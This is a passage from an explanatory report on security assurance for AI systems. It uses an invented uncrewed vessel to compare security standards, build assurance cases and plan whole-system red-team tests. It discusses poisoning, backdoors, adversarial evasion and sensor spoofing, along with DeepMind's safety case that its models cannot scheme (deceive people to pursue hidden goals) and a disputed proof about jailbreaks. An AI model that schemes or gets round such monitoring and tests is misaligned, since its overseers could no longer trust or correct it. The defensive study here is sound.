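ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, doesn't appear to fill this gap. Its entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation. A company could still use the standard to organise its work, but it should not expect a legal presumption from doing so.

The delay took effect in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

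Article 15 would probably not apply to the Bauza. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes or scientific research, and it leaves the requirements for marine equipment to EU rules under a separate directive. The article is still a useful benchmark for the vessel because it covers both attacks on the model and general resilience.

### How the lists compare

The table compares the documents by what they cover and how anyone would check them. "All four" means AI, system, data and software security.

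| Document | Security covered | Attack classes covered | Evidence demanded | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | All four, with little on sensors | Poisoning, recovery of training data and reverse engineering by name; evasion under "adversarial attacks" | Inventories, audit trails, plans, test results | No fixed assessor; the owner, a customer or an auditor |
| NIST overlay for predictive AI (outline) | All four, if the organisation has the SP 800-53 baseline | Evasion, poisoning, model theft, recovery of training data, denial of service | Records and tests for each control | The organisation's assessors; government bodies or approved assessors where rules require them |
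| SP 800-218A | Mainly AI, data and software | Mainly tampering with data, code and model files | Records of development practices | The developer, or a customer that asks |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | All four, at management level | Broad, including attackers who use AI | Current and planned security outcomes | The organisation itself |
| Article 15 | All four, in general terms | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks; other tampering in general terms | Technical documentation that shows conformity | The provider for most listed uses; an outside body for some uses and many products |

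None of these documents mentions AIS spoofing. The general duties to analyse threats or resist tampering could cover it, but only if the person applying them thinks of it. A team that wants a specific control for false ships would have to write its own or adapt one from the general catalogue, such as SI-22.

### Are control lists worth using?

Lists make systems easier to compare. A port authority choosing between two uncrewed vessels could ask both suppliers the same 72 questions. A manager with no training in machine learning can check whether a supplier publishes hashes or has tested its recovery plan, but would struggle to judge a proof about altered images. Lists also suit regulation because inspectors can check them. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) cites Australia, whose mandatory security rules for smart devices, in effect since March 2026, draw on an earlier ETSI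 baseline.

There is some evidence that people accept ETSI's list, but not that it prevents attacks. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* covers 123 responses to a consultation on the UK code, in which support for each of the 12 principles proposed at the time ranged from 83% to 90%. Neither EN 304 223 nor NIST's outline measures how far its controls reduce successful attacks.

The consultation also suggests that non-specialists may struggle to use the list alone. Respondents often asked for more guidance on implementing the code, so DSIT commissioned a separate guide. The list can still be useful, but "apply checks and sanitisation" means little to someone who doesn't know what poisoned data looks like.

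Control lists can also lead people to tick boxes without thinking about an attacker. The AI bills of materials described earlier, for example, are formally complete but often lack useful detail. Legal pressure could make this worse. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the voluntary Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. A company worried about being sued would then have a reason to show that it followed every item, even those that don't reduce its risk.

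The Plymouth team could have documents to support every mandatory provision of EN 304 223 and still miss ways for an attacker to put the false tanker on the Bauza's screen. Its supply-chain checks would make a tampered library less likely, and its access controls should make it harder for an intruder to reach the display. But access controls wouldn't stop a bribed labeller, who is authorised to change the labels. The camera model might resist 50 painted patterns in the team's tests, but the attacker could use a different one. The team could also complete its file without considering a false AIS message, because none of the 72 provisions mentions spoofed sensors or comparing one source with another.

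Control lists also go out of date. EN 304 223 appeared in December 2025 but cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which NIST had already replaced. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, but none of its provisions mention it. The provision that limits an AI system's permissions would still reduce the harm from such an attack.

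The team can reduce most of these problems by listing its own threats before it opens the standard. It can then record which controls address which threats. Any threat left without a control is a gap, while a control that matches no listed threat may be unnecessary or may point to an attack the team forgot. On the Bauza, a false AIS message would have no specific ETSI control, so the team would know to add the radar comparison. NIST's overlays already link controls to attacks, but only to those in its taxonomy, which has no entry for spoofing. Finding the missing threats takes people who understand both the vessel and AI, and an organisation that relies on a list may lack that expertise.

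## Arguing from the evidence that a system is secure enough

Matching threats to controls shows the Plymouth team which attacks it has no defence against. Someone still has to judge whether the defences are good enough to let the Bauza sail. An assurance case is a written argument for that judgement. It links a claim about the system to the supporting evidence and underlying assumptions, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they reject. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that standards and regulations already require such cases for cars, railway signalling, nuclear power and defence. Engineers usually call them safety cases or security cases, depending on the claim.

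### The parts of a case

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "nobody changed the training labels after the labellers signed them". The evidence might be a log of signature checks, and the argument explains why a log with no failed checks supports the claim. An assumption is something the case relies on without proving it, for example that only the labellers hold the signing keys.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the case they attack:

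- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An investigator might find an image whose label changed after signing.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The log might come from a computer that an intruder controlled.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. If the team concludes from the clean log that the labels are correct, it has forgotten that a bribed labeller can sign false ones.

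Most claims are too broad for one piece of evidence to support, so whoever writes the assurance case splits them into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. The split works only if the sub-claims together cover the whole of the original claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls the statement that they do a side claim, and it needs its own evidence.

### A three-phase process from US defence

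*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for building assurance cases. Most of its authors work in the US Department of Defense's office for AI. The top claim in every case is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risks.

| Phase | Main work | Documents |
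|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Describe the need, the system and its AI parts; define the claims; decide what evidence they need and who will review it | System description, list of claims, assurance plan |
| Establish | Run assessments, fix problems, check the fixes, have the case reviewed and accepted | Assurance cases, approved plan |
| Maintain | Monitor the system, control changes, reassess it, handle incidents | Updated plan; records of monitoring, changes and incidents |

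The framework lists no formal outputs for the last phase, so the table row for that phase is based on the activities the framework describes. The team can return to either of the earlier phases because of a finding in the last one.

Most organisations already have much of the evidence. A cybersecurity team has penetration test reports, a safety team has hazard analyses and a test team has performance results. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to cite these in the case instead of repeating the work, and to add AI-specific documents, such as tests with adversarial inputs, where they find a gap. Their example is a robot that passes a penetration test and a mechanical safety review, although neither checks whether an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously. Such gaps are harder to see because cybersecurity staff write about threats and exploits, while safety engineers write about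 hazards and mishaps.

The framework leaves the choice of methods, roles and acceptable risk to each programme. The paper proposing it says clearer requirements should speed up approval, but reports no trial of the framework. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) proposes a different end product, an assurance level that ranges from basic to high. It also describes its framework as conceptual and not yet validated in practice. A buyer can compare two levels quickly, but a level alone doesn't show which assumption, if wrong, would lower it.

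### A case for the vessel

The following case is an illustration, and every number in it is invented. It assumes that an operator steers the Bauza from shore and that the radar guard can stop it. The top claim is:

*Within 10 nautical miles of Plymouth, at speeds up to 10 knots, the attacker described below will cause the Bauza to collide in at most 1% of attempts.*

The case assumes an attacker who can send false AIS messages, jam the radio link, put painted objects in the water, bribe one labeller and break into one computer on shore. The attacker also has a copy of every model, but can't board the vessel. Without these limits, the claim would have to cover attackers as capable as a hostile navy. Because the attacker is assumed to have the models, the case needs no separate sub-claim about model theft, provided the testers had the same white-box access.

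| Attack class | Highest success rate | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.4% | Sea trials with painted objects; stopping tests of the radar guard | The objects give a radar echo |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 0.3% | Signed data records; a second labeller's check of a sample; guard tests | The second labeller is honest |
| AIS spoofing | 0.8% | Trials of the comparison with radar; tests of the limit on course changes | The radar data are genuine |
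| Compromised packages and files | 0.5% | Records of rejected test files; tests of the guard's isolation | The attacker doesn't have the signing key |
| Jamming | 0.2% | Trials with the radio link cut | Other ships can avoid a stopped vessel |

An attacker who uses one route per attempt will choose the best one, so the overall success rate is at most 0.8% and the top claim holds. An attacker who tries all five at once could succeed in up to

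0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2%

of attempts, which breaks the claim. Even 2.2% is a limit only if the attacks don't help one another, and some do. A false AIS message is more convincing with a buoy at the false position. The case therefore needs a sixth sub-claim about combined attacks, with its own trials, and a side claim that the list of attacks is complete.

The wording of the evidence matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the claim should be that it passed *N* in succession with no other failures. To be 95% confident that AIS spoofing succeeds in at most 0.8% of attempts, the team needs

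0.992^*N* ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ 373

trials without a collision. (Simulated collisions would do.) The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what a real attacker would try, which the next section takes up.

### What four separate reports would miss

Suppose the data, machine-learning, software and systems teams write separate reports. Each team finds its part within the limits above and assumes that the university's signing key is safe. But the university uses that same key for the labels, the software releases and the radar guard's settings, so an attacker who steals it can approve poisoned labels, replace the display program and set the guard's minimum distance to zero.

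Say the attacker gets the key in 2% of attempts and then always succeeds. The overall success rate becomes

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.008 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%,

although no team reported a figure above 0.8%. The team could give the guard its own key and keep it on a different computer. If stealing the release key alone then led to a collision only 10% of the time, the rate would be

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98%,

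which just meets the claim. If someone copied both keys to the same laptop for convenience, it would go back to 2.8%.

A shared data path can do similar damage. The evidence on evasion, poisoning and spoofing depends on radar, through either the cross-check or the guard. If both get their radar data through the same network switch, an intruder there can delete an echo from both. The sensor engineers would still report that the cross-check works, and the systems team would still report that the guard works. In a joined case, the switch appears as an assumption under three sub-claims, where a reviewer can notice it. This works only if the teams use the same name for the switch, because a reviewer who searches for "radar switch" won't find "navigation sensor input".

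Some specialists prefer to keep the arguments separate. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams run separate assurance activities and exchange information at set points, because their methods and professional outlooks differ. There is too little experience with combined cases to show which approach is better. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 11 had worked on cases that covered several qualities, but only two mentioned one that combined safety and security, and one of those two described a bad experience. A single case seems manageable for a vessel as small as the Bauza, but an aircraft maker with hundreds of engineers might do better with separate cases and one shared list of dependencies.

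### Component, phase or attack class

The vessel case splits its top claim by attack class. Authors can also split a top claim by component or life-cycle phase, and each choice makes some problems harder to see.

| Split | Main advantage | What it tends to miss | Example on the Bauza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Each team owns one branch | Harm from parts that all work correctly | A false AIS message passes through a sound receiver, detector and display |
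| Life-cycle phase | Follows the order in which teams produce documents | Attacks that span phases | A backdoor needs poisoned labels in training and a trigger at sea |
| Attack class | Follows the attacker's route to the harm | Unlisted attacks and shared components | One key protects several branches |

Accidents have shown that splitting by component can miss unexpected interactions between parts. Bloomfield and Rushby list disasters that involved such interactions, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. They add that engineers often draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it.

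Attack class is probably the best way to organize the main argument in a security case, because the author then has to trace each attack through to the harm. The team can add an index of components to identify shared components, and record the phase that produced each piece of evidence to identify what to renew after retraining.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 because many assurance cases have gaps in their reasoning. In a typical case, true sub-claims make the parent claim likely but don't guarantee it. In Assurance 2.0, steps should be deductive, meaning that true sub-claims guarantee a true parent claim, and authors must mark any gap that remains. For example, the sub-claims about the five attack classes guarantee the Bauza's top claim only together with the sub-claim about combinations and the side claim that the list is complete. Early in development,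 the author can mark a gap with an unsupported side claim that amounts to "something is missing here" and continue working.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure of this, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

It is near 0 for worthless evidence and near 1 for very strong evidence. Take the claim that the camera model has no backdoor, with invented probabilities. A clean model would pass the usual accuracy test 90% of the time and a backdoored one 88% of the time, which gives

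(0.90 − 0.88) / (0.90 + 0.88) ≈ 0.01.

Suppose a second labeller checking a sample would find no suspicious labels 95% of the time if the labels were honest and 30% of the time if they were poisoned. Finding none would then give a measure of 0.52. The accuracy test provides little evidence for this claim, however impressive it looks in a report. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise judging these probabilities as low, medium or high, since precise figures are rarely available. The same reasoning shows why test results become weaker evidence when someone retrains a model.

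The author then searches for defeaters and records how the team dealt with each. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when the team has dealt with every doubt it found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some small doubts will remain, but somebody must have examined and accepted them. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, if the team can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One unanswered question about who holds the signing key would therefore leave the Bauza's whole case unsupported until the team answered it, changed the system or formally accepted the remaining risk.

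It is hard to accept a risk when nobody knows what the attack would look like. Barrett and colleagues ran into this with a case that relied on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyber attack. Any doubt about the monitoring called for a risk assessment, but the assessors couldn't estimate the harm from an attack nobody had thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience. The Bauza's team will never prove that its list of attacks is complete, so for its side claim it could show that the radar guard stops the vessel for any strong echo, whatever deceived the rest of the system.

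### Writing towards the conclusion

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence that supports the conclusion and overlook the rest. Diemert and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that this confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the people who check a case are fallible and prone to this bias.

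One interviewee's team had written a safety case for each of several product releases. When the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and about a dozen of them were hard to fix. The search for defeaters may not fully explain this result, since any fresh and determined review might have found some of the same problems. The researchers also drew the interviewees from their own professional contacts and did not compare similar teams with and without defeaters.

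Another remedy is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is *not* secure. This team has the easier job because one strong defeater is enough, just as an attacker needs only one way in. On the Bauza, the team might start from the collision and work backwards to the shared key. Outside reviewers also help, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that such reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the case.

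Authors can also raise superficial doubts, or defeaters, that only make their case look more thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of this and recommends recording the reason for each defeater, especially when the team dismisses it. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that an author can inflate confidence by rewording ordinary claims as defeaters. They also had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

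A safety case published by Google DeepMind shows why developers need to assess the doubts about their argument as well as name them. The company argued that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. It listed defeaters that it called important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company did not quantify these risks or explain why they were acceptable. Outsiders were able to find these omissions because the company had published the case.

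### Confidence as a number

The Bauza's top claim contains a number, the 1% of attempts that may succeed, but confidence in the claim is a separate quantity. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and adds that such predictions are right 95% of the time.

Assurance 2.0 has two simple rules for combining confidence in *n* claims that must all be true. The product rule multiplies the probabilities, and the sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the separate doubts from 1:

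P(all true) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

Bauza's case has seven such claims: one for each of five attack classes, one for combined attacks and one for the completeness of the list. At 95% confidence in each, the product rule gives 70% confidence overall and the sum of doubts gives at least 65%. Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a case about cyber misuse, which also had seven probabilities. To reach 95% overall, they needed about 99.3% in each, which they consider extremely hard to achieve. With lower starting values, the product rule gave 20% and the sum of doubts gave a lower bound below zero.

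The answer also depends on how the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence without it. Suppose the only doubt about the seven claims is whether someone has stolen the key, with a 5% chance. Then the claims are either all true or all false, and confidence in all of them is 95%, not 70%. When either of two defences would be enough, a shared weakness instead lowers confidence, as in the earlier calculation with layers of defence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), by Bloomfield and Rushby, proposes a newer method that treats sub-claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

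Many specialists distrust such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who got implausible results from all 12 of the earlier methods they examined by slightly changing each method's own examples. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners in the interviews had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. One worried about having to explain to a regulator where a figure of 86% came from. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

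Rough numbers are still useful for finding weak points. The Plymouth team could lower its confidence in each claim in turn, see which change most affects its overall confidence, and focus its next month of testing there. For the decision to sail, it would do better to state the tolerated failure rate in the claim and describe the remaining doubts in words, because a figure of 70% would suggest more precision than the underlying estimates have.

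### Published cases and the acceptance of risk

Published work on AI cases offers few close precedents for the Bauza. DeepMind's case concerns what a model might do by itself, and the cyber misuse case, a template by Goemans and others, concerns what a model might help criminals do. Neither is mainly about attacks on the AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in published AI safety cases and offers reusable templates, which could save a security team some work. Experience with security cases is also limited outside AI, since only four of the 19 practitioners had written a case mainly about security.

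Even a perfect argument doesn't settle who may decide that 1% is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues point out that established standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Advanced general-purpose AI has no equivalent, so its developers decide for themselves. In the US defence framework, a system counts as assured only when the relevant stakeholders have accepted its top-level case, but each programme chooses those stakeholders and their criteria. The review of DeepMind's case suggests that reviewers should estimate the remaining risk before they read the developer's assessment, so that the assessment doesn't influence their estimate.

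For the Bauza, the university would own the risk and a named person would sign for it. Suppose that person expects two attacks a year. At a 1% success rate, this means at most one collision in 50 years on average. The harbour authority might expect ten attacks a year, which means at most one collision in ten years on average. They could agree on all the evidence in the case and still disagree about whether the vessel should sail. The people most likely to be hurt are in other boats and don't help write the case, so the harbour authority is better placed than the university to set the limit.

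## Testing the combined process and keeping its results current

The Bauza's assurance case needed 373 trials without a collision to support its figure for AIS spoofing. Those trials are good evidence only if they resemble real attacks and the vessel has not changed since. They also test only one of the things people may mean when they ask whether a security process works.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | How much exists |
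|---|---|---|
| Does each control do its job? | Tests of one control at a time, with attacks adapted to it | A lot, although many published tests used weak attacks |
| Does the whole system resist attack? | Attempts to cause the final harm while every control is running | A few tests, mostly on prototypes |
| Does following the process make systems more secure? | A comparison of similar systems whose developers did and did not follow it | Very little |

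A test result can easily be mistaken for the answer to a different question. A program that rejects 1,000 altered model files works well, but it doesn't stop an attacker from broadcasting a false AIS message. If a red team then fails to make the Bauza collide, the Plymouth team has evidence about the whole vessel. The team still doesn't know whether the combined process made the vessel safer, because separate teams might have fitted the same radar guard.

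To find out, researchers would need a group of similar systems. Half of the developers would follow the joined process, and the other half would protect each part separately with the same budget. The same attackers would then try to break all the systems. Suppose they could break 60% of the separately protected systems and 40% of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

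(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

systems in each group. Nobody will build 188 uncrewed vessels for this, although student teams could secure copies of a small simulated one.

None of the frameworks and control lists described earlier includes such evidence. For now, the case for a combined process depends on tests of its parts and of a few whole systems.

### Designing a test of the whole vessel

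The Plymouth team could start with a table that has a row for each attack class and a column for each layer of defence. In each cell, it would write the effect it expects the layer to have on that attack. For example, signed releases should stop a replaced display program but have no effect on a painted buoy. If no layer in a row has any effect, the system has no defence against that attack.

Testing all 496 pairings of attacks and layers would take too long (the five attack classes in the assurance case can be combined in 31 ways, and the four layers can be switched on or off in 16). A more realistic plan tests each attack alone and in pairs (15 cases), first with all the layers running and then with each one switched off in turn (five cases). At 300 simulated trials for each of these 75 pairings, the plan takes 22,500 runs, or about 63 hours on one computer if a run takes ten seconds. The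 team could keep its sea trials for the attacks that succeeded most often in simulation and for physical effects that simulators model badly.

This plan covers only attacks that the team has thought of, so the team should next test the system against adaptive attackers. These attackers should have the models, the thresholds and the design documents, and they should try to cause a collision instead of a wrong label. They should be free to combine routes and to redesign the attack after each failure. The team should also fix the attackers' budget in advance and publish it, since a defence can pass a short test but fail under a slightly longer one.

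The next table shows what switching off layers can reveal about one attack, a false AIS message with a buoy at the false position. The processing times come from the vessel experiment and are rounded, and the other figures are invented.

| Layers switched off | Attempts that end in a collision | Needless stops per 100 hours without an attack | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5 | 0.28 s |
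| Comparison of sensors | 1% | 5 | 0.10 s |
| Steering limits | 4% | 5 | 0.28 s |
| Radar guard | 20% | 1 | 0.28 s |
| Comparison of sensors and radar guard | 60% | 1 | 0.10 s |

The last row shows that comparing the sensors prevents many collisions when the radar guard fails, although the first four rows make it look like a waste of 0.18 seconds. When two layers can each make up for the loss of the other, both can look unnecessary if the team removes only one at a time, so it should also remove them in pairs. The attackers also need a chance to redesign the attack for each row, because an attack built to get past all the layers may work poorly against the ones that remain, which would make the missing layer seem less important than it is.

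The third column matters because operators who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. Suppose the comparison of sensors raises an alarm in 90% of attacks and in 1% of ordinary hours. In a year with 2,000 hours at sea and two attacks, the operator would get an average of about 20 false alarms and 1.8 real ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. The team should therefore run some trials with real operators who don't know when an attack is coming.

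### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

A model can have high average accuracy and still be insecure, though developers often offer that accuracy as evidence of security. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test images show a buoy with a certain painted pattern, and the camera model gets all ten wrong. Those errors lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but an attacker who knows the pattern can fool the model whenever they like. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all.

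Average confidence is also a poor measure because attackers can raise it, as the altered pixels did in the vessel experiment. The average can also improve while one important contact disappears from the screen. The rate of collisions, the time before the operator notices the attack and the cost of a successful attack are harder to measure, but they reflect the harm the owner wants to prevent.

### What 300 trials without a success prove

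Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

For 300 trials, the upper bound is 0.99%. One success would raise it to about 1.6% and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

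Independence is hard to achieve. If the team paints ten patterns and sails past each one 30 times, it has 300 trials but may have learned little more from the last 29 passes than from the first. If each pattern either always works or never works, the team has really tested ten cases. The upper bound on the share of patterns that work is then

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Even 300 separate patterns say little about a determined attacker, who doesn't choose at random. Suppose 20 of 10,000 possible patterns fool the whole system. Each of these 20 has a 97% chance of being absent from a random sample of 300, so the team will miss all of them with a probability of about

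0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

Its report would give an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for a random pattern, since the true rate is 0.2%. But an attacker with a copy of the models could search for one of the 20 and then succeed almost every time. The 0.8% for AIS spoofing in the assurance case has the same weakness, because it applies only to the kinds of message the team tried.

A better unit is the whole campaign, in which one group of attackers has a fixed time to find any way through. If five independent groups each fail, the upper bound on the share of similar groups that would succeed is 45%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 failed campaigns, which few owners could pay for. A plain description of the effort is often more useful than a percentage. For example, a report could state that two specialists with full access to the models spent ten days looking for a way to cause a collision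 and found none.

### Tests of whole military systems

Defence agencies have done some of the most relevant work because they expect capable attackers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme in 2019. It focused on defences for machine learning models and on public tools for testing them, such as the Armory platform. This work is mainly useful for assessing individual defences.

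The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the Air Force include attacks on the AI component in ordinary cybersecurity tests of complete systems, since intruders who get into the software and networks may be a larger risk than novel attacks on the model. It also recommends that testers imitate an adversary at every stage, from development to retraining, and work closely with red teams. Known attacks could then become part of the regular tests.

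The committee considered it impossible to test every backdoor trigger. For backdoors that degrade overall performance, it proposed that testers simulate one, make the model fail and check that a separate monitor detects the failure. On the Bauza, the team could train a copy of the camera model with a trigger they choose, put that trigger on a buoy and see whether the radar guard stops the vessel. This tests the response without having to guess the attacker's trigger. A monitor that only tracks average performance would miss a backdoor that affects a single kind of buoy.

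DARPA's later programme, SABER, is closer to a test of the whole system. According to ExecutiveGov, it aims to build a red team that uses physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques to test autonomous air and ground systems that US forces could field within one to three years. DARPA says researchers have usually tried such attacks in simulations or under controlled conditions, so the risks on a battlefield remain largely unknown. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine these attacks.

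Two details of the design are useful for civilian tests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, so that DARPA can see how much difference access makes. The team must also consider effects on multiple sensors. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported that the programme would last about two years in four stages. No results seem to be public yet. Even good results would show only how well particular vehicles resist attack, not whether joined defences work better than separate ones.

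### The NIST proof and continuous testing

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026, after a preprint in December 2025.

In that preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts to a language model. A checker *C* examines a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* proves it. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement *T* for which

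*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*.

The proof adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It has four steps:

1. Let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a blocked prompt.
2. There are finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer but infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. So *T* is true for some *x*.
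3. Suppose the checker could verify *T* for one of these prompts. A search program could then try every blocked prompt with every possible proof, and output the first *x* that passes.
4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the program is only about 10,020 bits long. It would output *x*, although the checker had just verified that no program so short can do so. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify *T*.

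The theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Vassilev adds a second theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, but its proof has a gap. In one of its two cases, short programs output every blocked prompt, so *T* is false. This case doesn't satisfy the theorem, which requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. Vassilev counts it because the checker doesn't verify *T*, but a checker is correct to reject a false statement.

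The theorem does not show that some prompts will get past any policy, as Vassilev concludes, or that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, as NIST's announcement claims. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or gets through. The prompt *x* also comes from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem applies even to a system that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak.

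*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses Chaitin's result to argue that no fixed formal verifier can certify every input that complies with a policy, once the inputs are complex enough. A verifier that fails to certify some harmless inputs doesn't necessarily let harmful ones through.

Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates against newly found attacks, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible because attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them.

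That calculation has to include reuse, since Vassilev warns that attackers soon try an exploit on other systems with the same weakness. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a pattern that fools the Bauza's model, and a successful attack is worth $20,000 to the attacker. A single attack would lose $30,000, but if ten vessels run the same model, the cost falls to $5,000 per vessel and the attack becomes profitable.

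### When test results expire

A test result applies to the versions and conditions that the testers used. A retrained detector is an obvious change, but small changes can matter too. The National Academies' committee points out that a sensor software update can change the data enough to affect a model. The table gives illustrative rules for the Bauza.

| Change | Evidence now in doubt | What to repeat |
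|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced detector | Every attack test that involved the detector | All simulated attacks, then the worst cases at sea |
| New recordings or labels | Checks for poisoning and backdoors | Provenance checks now, attack tests after retraining |
| Updated library, display program or settings | Tests of that software and of any layer that depends on it | Signature, isolation and layer tests |
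| New sensor or sensor software | Comparison of sensors, radar guard | Sensor matching and stopping tests |
| New harbour, season or top speed | False alarm rates, stopping distances | Trials in normal operation |
| Newly published attack | The claim that the list of attacks is complete | A new row in the test plan, with an adapted version of the attack |
| Stolen key, incident or burst of unexplained alarms | Every claim that relies on the affected part | An investigation before the next voyage |

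The team can automate part of this by storing the digest of every tested file with the test result. Software can then mark a result as out of date when a file on the vessel no longer matches its stored digest. Digests don't work for a language model that an outside company hosts, because the company may change the model without giving its customers a file to check. A customer can ask for a fixed version and run the same set of test prompts every day to look for changes. New attacks and new harbours don't change any digest, so somebody has to watch for them. Every result should also have an expiry date in case they miss one.

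Frequent updates also weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose the team retrains the camera model every month and runs 25 trials on each version, all without a successful attack. After a year it has 300 clean trials, but only 25 of them used the current model. Those 25 alone give an upper bound of 11% on the attack success rate, whereas all 300 would give 1%. The earlier trials count only as far as the team can show that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

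Installing a security patch before a full retest is risky, but waiting for the retest leaves a known flaw open. The team could install an urgent patch after a short test, then keep the vessel slow and close to shore until the remaining tests are complete.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that occasional, document-based audits can't keep up with AI agents that change quickly. They compared 13 audit frameworks and found that they lacked the automation and continuous monitoring such agents require. Their alternative turns evidence from different tools into passes and failures, then combines these into a result for each claim, system and organisation. A failed control can therefore immediately cast doubt on the claim that depends on it.

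They rated their own proposal as ready for continuous use, but they used a benchmark they had designed. They also applied the proposal to Microsoft 365 Copilot. This shows that someone can connect a real product's evidence to a set of rules, but not that doing so prevents attacks. More fundamentally, automation makes known tests easy to repeat, but every result can remain a pass after someone publishes an attack that none of the tests include.

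### Independent audits

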